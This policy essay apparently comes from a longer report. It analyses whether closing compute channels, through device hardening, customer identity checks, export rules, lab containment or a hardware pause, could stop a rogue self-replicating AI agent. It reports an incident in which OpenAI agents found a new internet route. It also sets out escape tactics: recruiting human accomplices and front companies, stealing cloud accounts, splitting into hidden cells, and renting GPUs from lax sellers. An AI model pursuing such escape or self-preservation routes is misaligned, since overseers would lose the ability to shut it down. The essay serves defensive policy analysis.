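Applying these results to a rogue agent is conjecture, because nobody has closed a channel to an agent that needed to find its own compute. The closest case is the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's agents lost one route to the internet and soon found another, but they never had to look for machines to run on.

Lack of skill would probably hold an agent back less than it held back car thieves, because one copy that works out how to get past a defence can send the method to all the others. The copies of Guan and colleagues' experimental worm already shared passwords with each other. After the first raid, booter operators typically took eight hours to get a site running once they had registered a new address. After the second raid, they took two. An agent that had prepared might need only minutes to set itself up on a new machine.

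Eight months after Coinhive closed, some websites were still trying to contact it, and some customers of the seized booters kept sending them orders for months. Habit would hardly matter for an AI agent, which soon finds out that it has lost a machine because the copy on that machine stops responding.

Fear of arrest would also have less effect on a rogue agent than on human offenders. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on online advertisements telling people that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed level for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. An agent can't go to prison, although a human accomplice can. The agent might still avoid channels where it would probably be discovered.

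Some booter operators gave up and looked for work as programmers, and many websites could earn more from advertising than from mining. An agent that needs compute to keep running has no such alternative, so it might try harder than anyone in these cases. An agent that wants extra compute only to finish a task faster might accept less.

The need for people and paperwork looks more durable. Smuggling requires someone to receive the servers, install them and pay for the electricity. Renting thousands of GPUs usually requires a company that can sign a contract. An agent can't remove these requirements by learning quickly, and running more copies helps only a little. A thousand copies could apply to a thousand sellers, but the sellers may notice if the applications look alike. This need could disappear if a human agreed to help or if sellers didn't check identities.

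Closing a channel could also leave an agent unable to look for another one. The owner of a raided booter loses a website and can buy another the next morning, but an agent that loses every machine it runs on can't switch channels unless an accomplice or an automatic backup restarts it. Closing several channels at once might therefore do much more damage than closing them one after another. A six-week disruption made little difference to the market in DDoS attacks, but it could give defenders enough time to find an agent's remaining copies.

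## Rules and expert judgement on closing the other channels

Most government rules about AI chips are meant to keep the chips from Chinese companies. They would do little to stop a rogue agent from renting a few GPUs in an American's name, so in December 2026 the rental channel still seemed open to an agent with money and a human helper. Stricter rules could probably deny an agent most of the compute it might want, but some researchers doubt that they could deny it all compute.

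### An exchange about paying for compute

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that AI agents able to copy themselves and adapt might spread until no one could stop them. Segerie thought much would depend on whether an agent could keep earning enough to rent a GPU, say $1 an hour. Even if the cloud companies restarted all their machines, the agent could spread again from one surviving copy.

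Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, was more hopeful. In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, he asked whether the idea was that agents would get money from crime and then buy compute legally. If so, he thought the crimes would be hard to stop but the payments relatively easy. He added that an agent would be easier to detect and shut down the more copies it had working for it.

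Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, who two years later helped investigate OpenAI's agents, were less confident. Wijk said he could buy or rent gaming cards and H100s from many places with hardly any identity checks. An agent could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or have someone set up a fake AI startup. If the United States and its allies confiscated gaming cards, other countries might keep laxer rules to attract AI developers. Greenblatt wasn't sure whether an agent would do better buying compute or stealing it. He thought closing the legal route would require controlling who buys or rents servers with eight H100s, which could be very difficult.

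Wijk also thought an agent could install its GPUs in ordinary office buildings, because running a model takes fairly little power. The power needed depends on the model. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, which an office can probably supply. The 20 servers needed for a 10-trillion-parameter model would draw about 200 kilowatts, which a landlord would notice. An agent could put one server in each of 20 offices, but it would then need 20 leases and 20 people to sign them.

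Wijk suggested that an agent could avoid the police by splitting into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security methods, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have survived in a similar way. But he conceded to Ngo that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and sellers handled new GPUs with more care. He did not claim that rogue agents could get even 5% of all GPUs.

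Ngo and Wijk could both be right, because an agent can survive on a tiny share of the world's compute. One ten-thousandth of the compute that companies were probably running at the end of 2025 would be 1,600 H100-equivalents, enough for ten copies of the 160-GPU arrangement. Rules could therefore stop an agent from competing with a large AI company long before they stopped it from running.

Agents might also struggle to earn the money. A commenter under Segerie's post argued that companies will run their own AI agents to do the same paid work. Competition would push the price of that work down towards the cost of the compute, leaving a rogue agent barely able to cover its costs. If this is right, a rogue agent won't be able to finance its growth through honest work, but the argument doesn't apply to fraud or ransomware.

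### The case for checking customers

Lennart Heim studies how governments can use compute to regulate AI. In 80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he argues that limiting access to supercomputers is more promising than trying to control algorithms or data, because chips are physical objects and much easier to contain.

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute. Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider role for the companies in *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which they would secure their hardware, keep records, verify what customers were doing, and act against those who broke the rules.

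A scheme limited to very large customers would hardly affect an agent that needs only enough compute to survive. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 160 H100s would take about 50 years to perform that many. Such a threshold could still catch an agent training a model to rival the best ones.

Checks on every customer would reach smaller agents, but an agent could respond by stealing accounts. A cloud company can verify a customer carefully and still know nothing about an agent that later logs in with that customer's password. Stricter checks on new customers therefore work better if account holders also protect their keys and the company watches for sudden changes in use.

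But even imperfect checks can make hardening devices more effective. In the earlier example, a gaming PC cost 10 cents an hour to hijack and 20 cents to rent, so an agent that lost access to devices could replace only half of its hijacked compute. If identity checks forced the agent to pay a human to rent on its behalf, and this raised the rental price to 40 cents, it could replace only a quarter. These prices are partly guesses, but anything that makes renting more expensive leaves the agent less able to replace the PCs it loses.

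Somebody also has to act when a check fails. *How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether a cloud company told about a rogue AI on its servers would believe the caller, and whether it would have the legal right to shut the AI down. Cloud contracts usually let the company suspend a customer for fraud or hacking, so it often has a right to act. It may have more trouble believing the caller, because a rented server running a rogue agent can look like any other server running a model.

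### The American proposal to check foreign customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have gone much further than a threshold for large customers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. BIS presented it as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services, and compared it with existing checks in other industries.

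The requirement to name beneficial owners would have been useful against a rogue agent. An agent can register a company with convincing documents, but it would have had to present some human as the owner. The rule's weakness was that it covered only foreign customers. A compute provider would have had to establish where each customer came from, and an agent could have used an American's stolen identity.

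The rule seems never to have taken effect. It rested on two presidential orders, one that Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, and one that Biden signed in 2023. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. The 2021 order also called for identity checks, so the government could return to the idea without a new law.

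In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill in Congress, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports could help the government find an agent that a company already suspects, but they would not affect a seller that prefers not to look for misuse.

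### Rules on remote access and chip sales

American export controls long covered selling chips but did not clearly cover renting them out, so Chinese companies could legally rent many abroad. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips, issue licences for it and impose penalties. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supported the bill's aim but argued that the Senate version defined cloud services too narrowly.

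The Commerce Department itself then released a rule on 16 November that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, a form agencies normally use when they want a rule to take effect before they have dealt with public comments.

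Sellers outside China will have to find out more about their customers to obey the new rule, and some may discover other kinds of front company. But the rule requires them to determine whether a customer is Chinese. An agent whose human helper runs a real business in Canada could answer the seller's questions truthfully and still get its GPUs.

One rule does require identity checks, though only from a few buyers. In January 2026 the Bureau published conditions in the Federal Register for licensed sales of certain AI chips to China. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to customers in the United States, and the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Some data centres in China may therefore have a stricter legal duty than many in America to check who uses their American chips.

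The most important rule for the purchase channel concerns where a buyer has its headquarters. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in another country. An agent can avoid this rule by choosing a front company with no link to China.

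The government also considered requiring permits for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew the draft rule in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Permits could have helped officials learn who was buying chips, even in friendly countries. Without them, an agent's accomplice can look for a country where American chips arrive with little scrutiny.

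Another approach is to track chips after they are sold. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. A chip verified to be in its documented location, such as Malaysia, would satisfy that requirement even if a rogue agent were using it, so location checks work mainly against smuggling.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have described a far stricter system as part of what it would take to halt AI development. According to a newsletter by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, it includes tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, building location tracking into the hardware, moving compute into a small number of registered data centres, and inspecting those centres. These measures would narrow the server, rental and purchase channels, and would make Wijk's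 offices full of GPUs illegal. No country has adopted anything like this system.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of powerful models, but it doesn't require cloud companies to verify who rents their GPUs. The EU has been stricter about devices. Its Cyber Resilience Act, like the rule on car immobilisers, puts the burden of hardening on manufacturers, who will have to design connected products securely and provide security updates. The main duties are due to apply from December 2027.

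The EU may therefore make devices harder to hijack before anyone makes GPUs harder to rent. A rogue agent would lose little if renting cost it about as much as hijacking. Securing devices first makes more sense as a way to protect households from ordinary crime, which is the law's purpose.

China has required many online services to collect users' real identities since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and its cloud companies generally verify customers. This makes it harder to rent compute anonymously, but a person can lend or sell a verified account. The law is also meant to make people traceable rather than to detect software acting on its own.

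### How strictly sellers check

Evidence on how carefully GPU sellers check their customers is mostly anecdotal. Besides Wijk's remark, one participant in the 2024 discussion reported renting three servers with eight H100s each the previous week, without any know-your-customer check. Those 24 GPUs have about 1.9 terabytes of memory, enough for a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. At the October 2026 price, renting them would cost $66 an hour.

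Such anecdotes don't show how an agent would fare. A customer who pays with a valid bank card may not notice any check, because the bank has already done it. Sellers might also behave differently when demand is high and they can choose their customers. The identity checks in RepliBench are only simulated.

Researchers could measure the practice by sending test customers to a sample of sellers. Some would have complete papers, some would have a company with no visible owner, and some would pay in cryptocurrency. The researchers could report what share of sellers accepted each type, and for how many GPUs, without naming the sellers. If 5% of sellers accepted a given type rather than 50%, an agent that wants thousands of GPUs might not find enough among those sellers, while an agent that wants one GPU would only have to try more sellers.

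### Containment inside AI companies

Developers can close the facility channel without anyone else's cooperation. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

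In 35 seconds, a copy writing 50 tokens a second produces 1,750 tokens, about three pages. But a fast halt would have made little difference in July, because for 12 days nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to order one. Cutting off internet access matters more, because it works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

Containment also helps with the other channels. An agent that can't move its weights out of the building can't run itself on a hijacked PC, a stolen account or a rented GPU, however easy those are to get. The exception is an agent based on an open-weight model, whose weights are already public.

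These measures are one company's policy, and another company could choose weaker ones. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted Congress to deal with containment after the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act was not law at the start of December, and its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

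### A pause that spares household devices

Buterin's soft pause would narrow several channels at once by switching off industrial AI hardware. It would spare consumer hardware, so its effect would depend on how much compute households hold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that industrial hardware has 100 units of compute and household devices have 10, or 9% of the total. If the pause cuts industrial compute by 99%, one industrial unit remains. Households then hold 91% of what is left, and the total has fallen from 110 units to 11, a cut of 90%.

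If household compute is a fraction *d* of industrial compute and the pause cuts industrial compute by a fraction *x*, total compute falls by a fraction *x*/(1 + *d*). The table uses a 99% cut in industrial compute and invented values of *d*.

| Household compute relative to industrial | Household share before the pause | Household share during the pause | Fall in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
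| 1% | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 83% | 94% |
| 10% | 9% | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 23% | 97% | 76% |

Buterin wants to cut total compute by 90–99%. Even if every industrial chip stopped, a 99% cut would be possible only if household compute were at most about 1% of industrial compute. For a 90% cut, the limit is about 11%. If gaming cards hold about 3.3 million H100-equivalents and companies have bought about 60 million by the end of 2026, household compute is near 5% of industrial compute, so a 90% cut looks achievable but a 99% cut doesn't. Counting ordinary PCs and phones would raise that percentage.

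Device security matters more during such a pause. In the invented case with 10 household units, an agent that hijacks 5% of them has half a unit, which is less than 0.5% of the world's compute before the pause and 4.5% during it. The agent would also have half as much compute as all the industrial hardware still running, which may include the machines defenders are using to look for it.

An agent with a 10-trillion-parameter model can't do much on home PCs, so the pause would be effective against it whether or not households had secured them. An agent with a small model could run on them, but it could also rent gaming cards from their owners or buy them in shops, because the pause exempts those cards however the agent gets them. Hardening household PCs would deny a small-model agent much compute only if renting and buying consumer cards also became difficult.

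The pause would also take years to prepare, because machines already in use don't have the special chip that Buterin's version needs. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI chips to roughly triple in 2026. If it tripled every year and no old chips wore out, those without the special chip would still make up 11% of the stock after two years and would fall below 1% only after a little more than four. Governments could order the owners of older data centres to switch them off, but they could then also exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin's design is supposed to prevent.

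One argument in the 2024 discussion was that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown in AI development could also throttle rogue agents. The reply was that cutting the agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing development, and that powerful agents at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. The 20% figure is a guess, but a pause would not reach an agent already running on household PCs.

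### How time changes the answer

Buterin's rule of thumb is that laptops trail supercomputers by about five years. If that holds, a pause of one or two years would end well before household machines caught up. But if small models kept improving as fast as Epoch AI found in 2025, a gaming card could, before the pause ended, run a model as good as the best ones available when it began.

Small models probably wouldn't keep improving at that rate, because developers train them on industrial hardware, often with the help of larger models, and the pause would stop most of that work. An agent would be left mainly with small models released before the pause. The timing of those releases could therefore matter as much as the number of devices, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

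Over a longer period, household devices will probably hold a shrinking share of the world's compute, while each device becomes more useful to an agent. Suppose household compute starts at 5% of industrial compute and grows by 30% a year (an invented rate), while industrial compute triples each year. After two years the household share would be just under 1%, and a pause could come close to Buterin's upper target. But households would have 69% more compute, and it would run better models. Devices would matter less to an agent that needs thousands of GPUs, but an agent that needs a single foothold would have more machines to choose from.

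The same growth is why Wijk expects rogue agents' position to get worse. If sellers tracked every new GPU from now on, the untracked ones would soon be a small part of the supply. But the number of untracked GPUs would fall only as they broke down, and an agent in hiding could use them for years.

Owners may also guard their machines better as compute becomes more valuable. Someone who earns money by renting out a gaming card has a reason to notice when a stranger is using it. That incentive is weak at 20 cents an hour, and it comes from a rental market that an agent could use too.

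Hardening devices is slower than any of this. If all new PCs were secure from 2028 and households replaced a sixth of their PCs each year, a third of the old ones would still be in use in 2032. Governments that want household devices to be secure during a pause would have to start years before they know whether they will need a pause.
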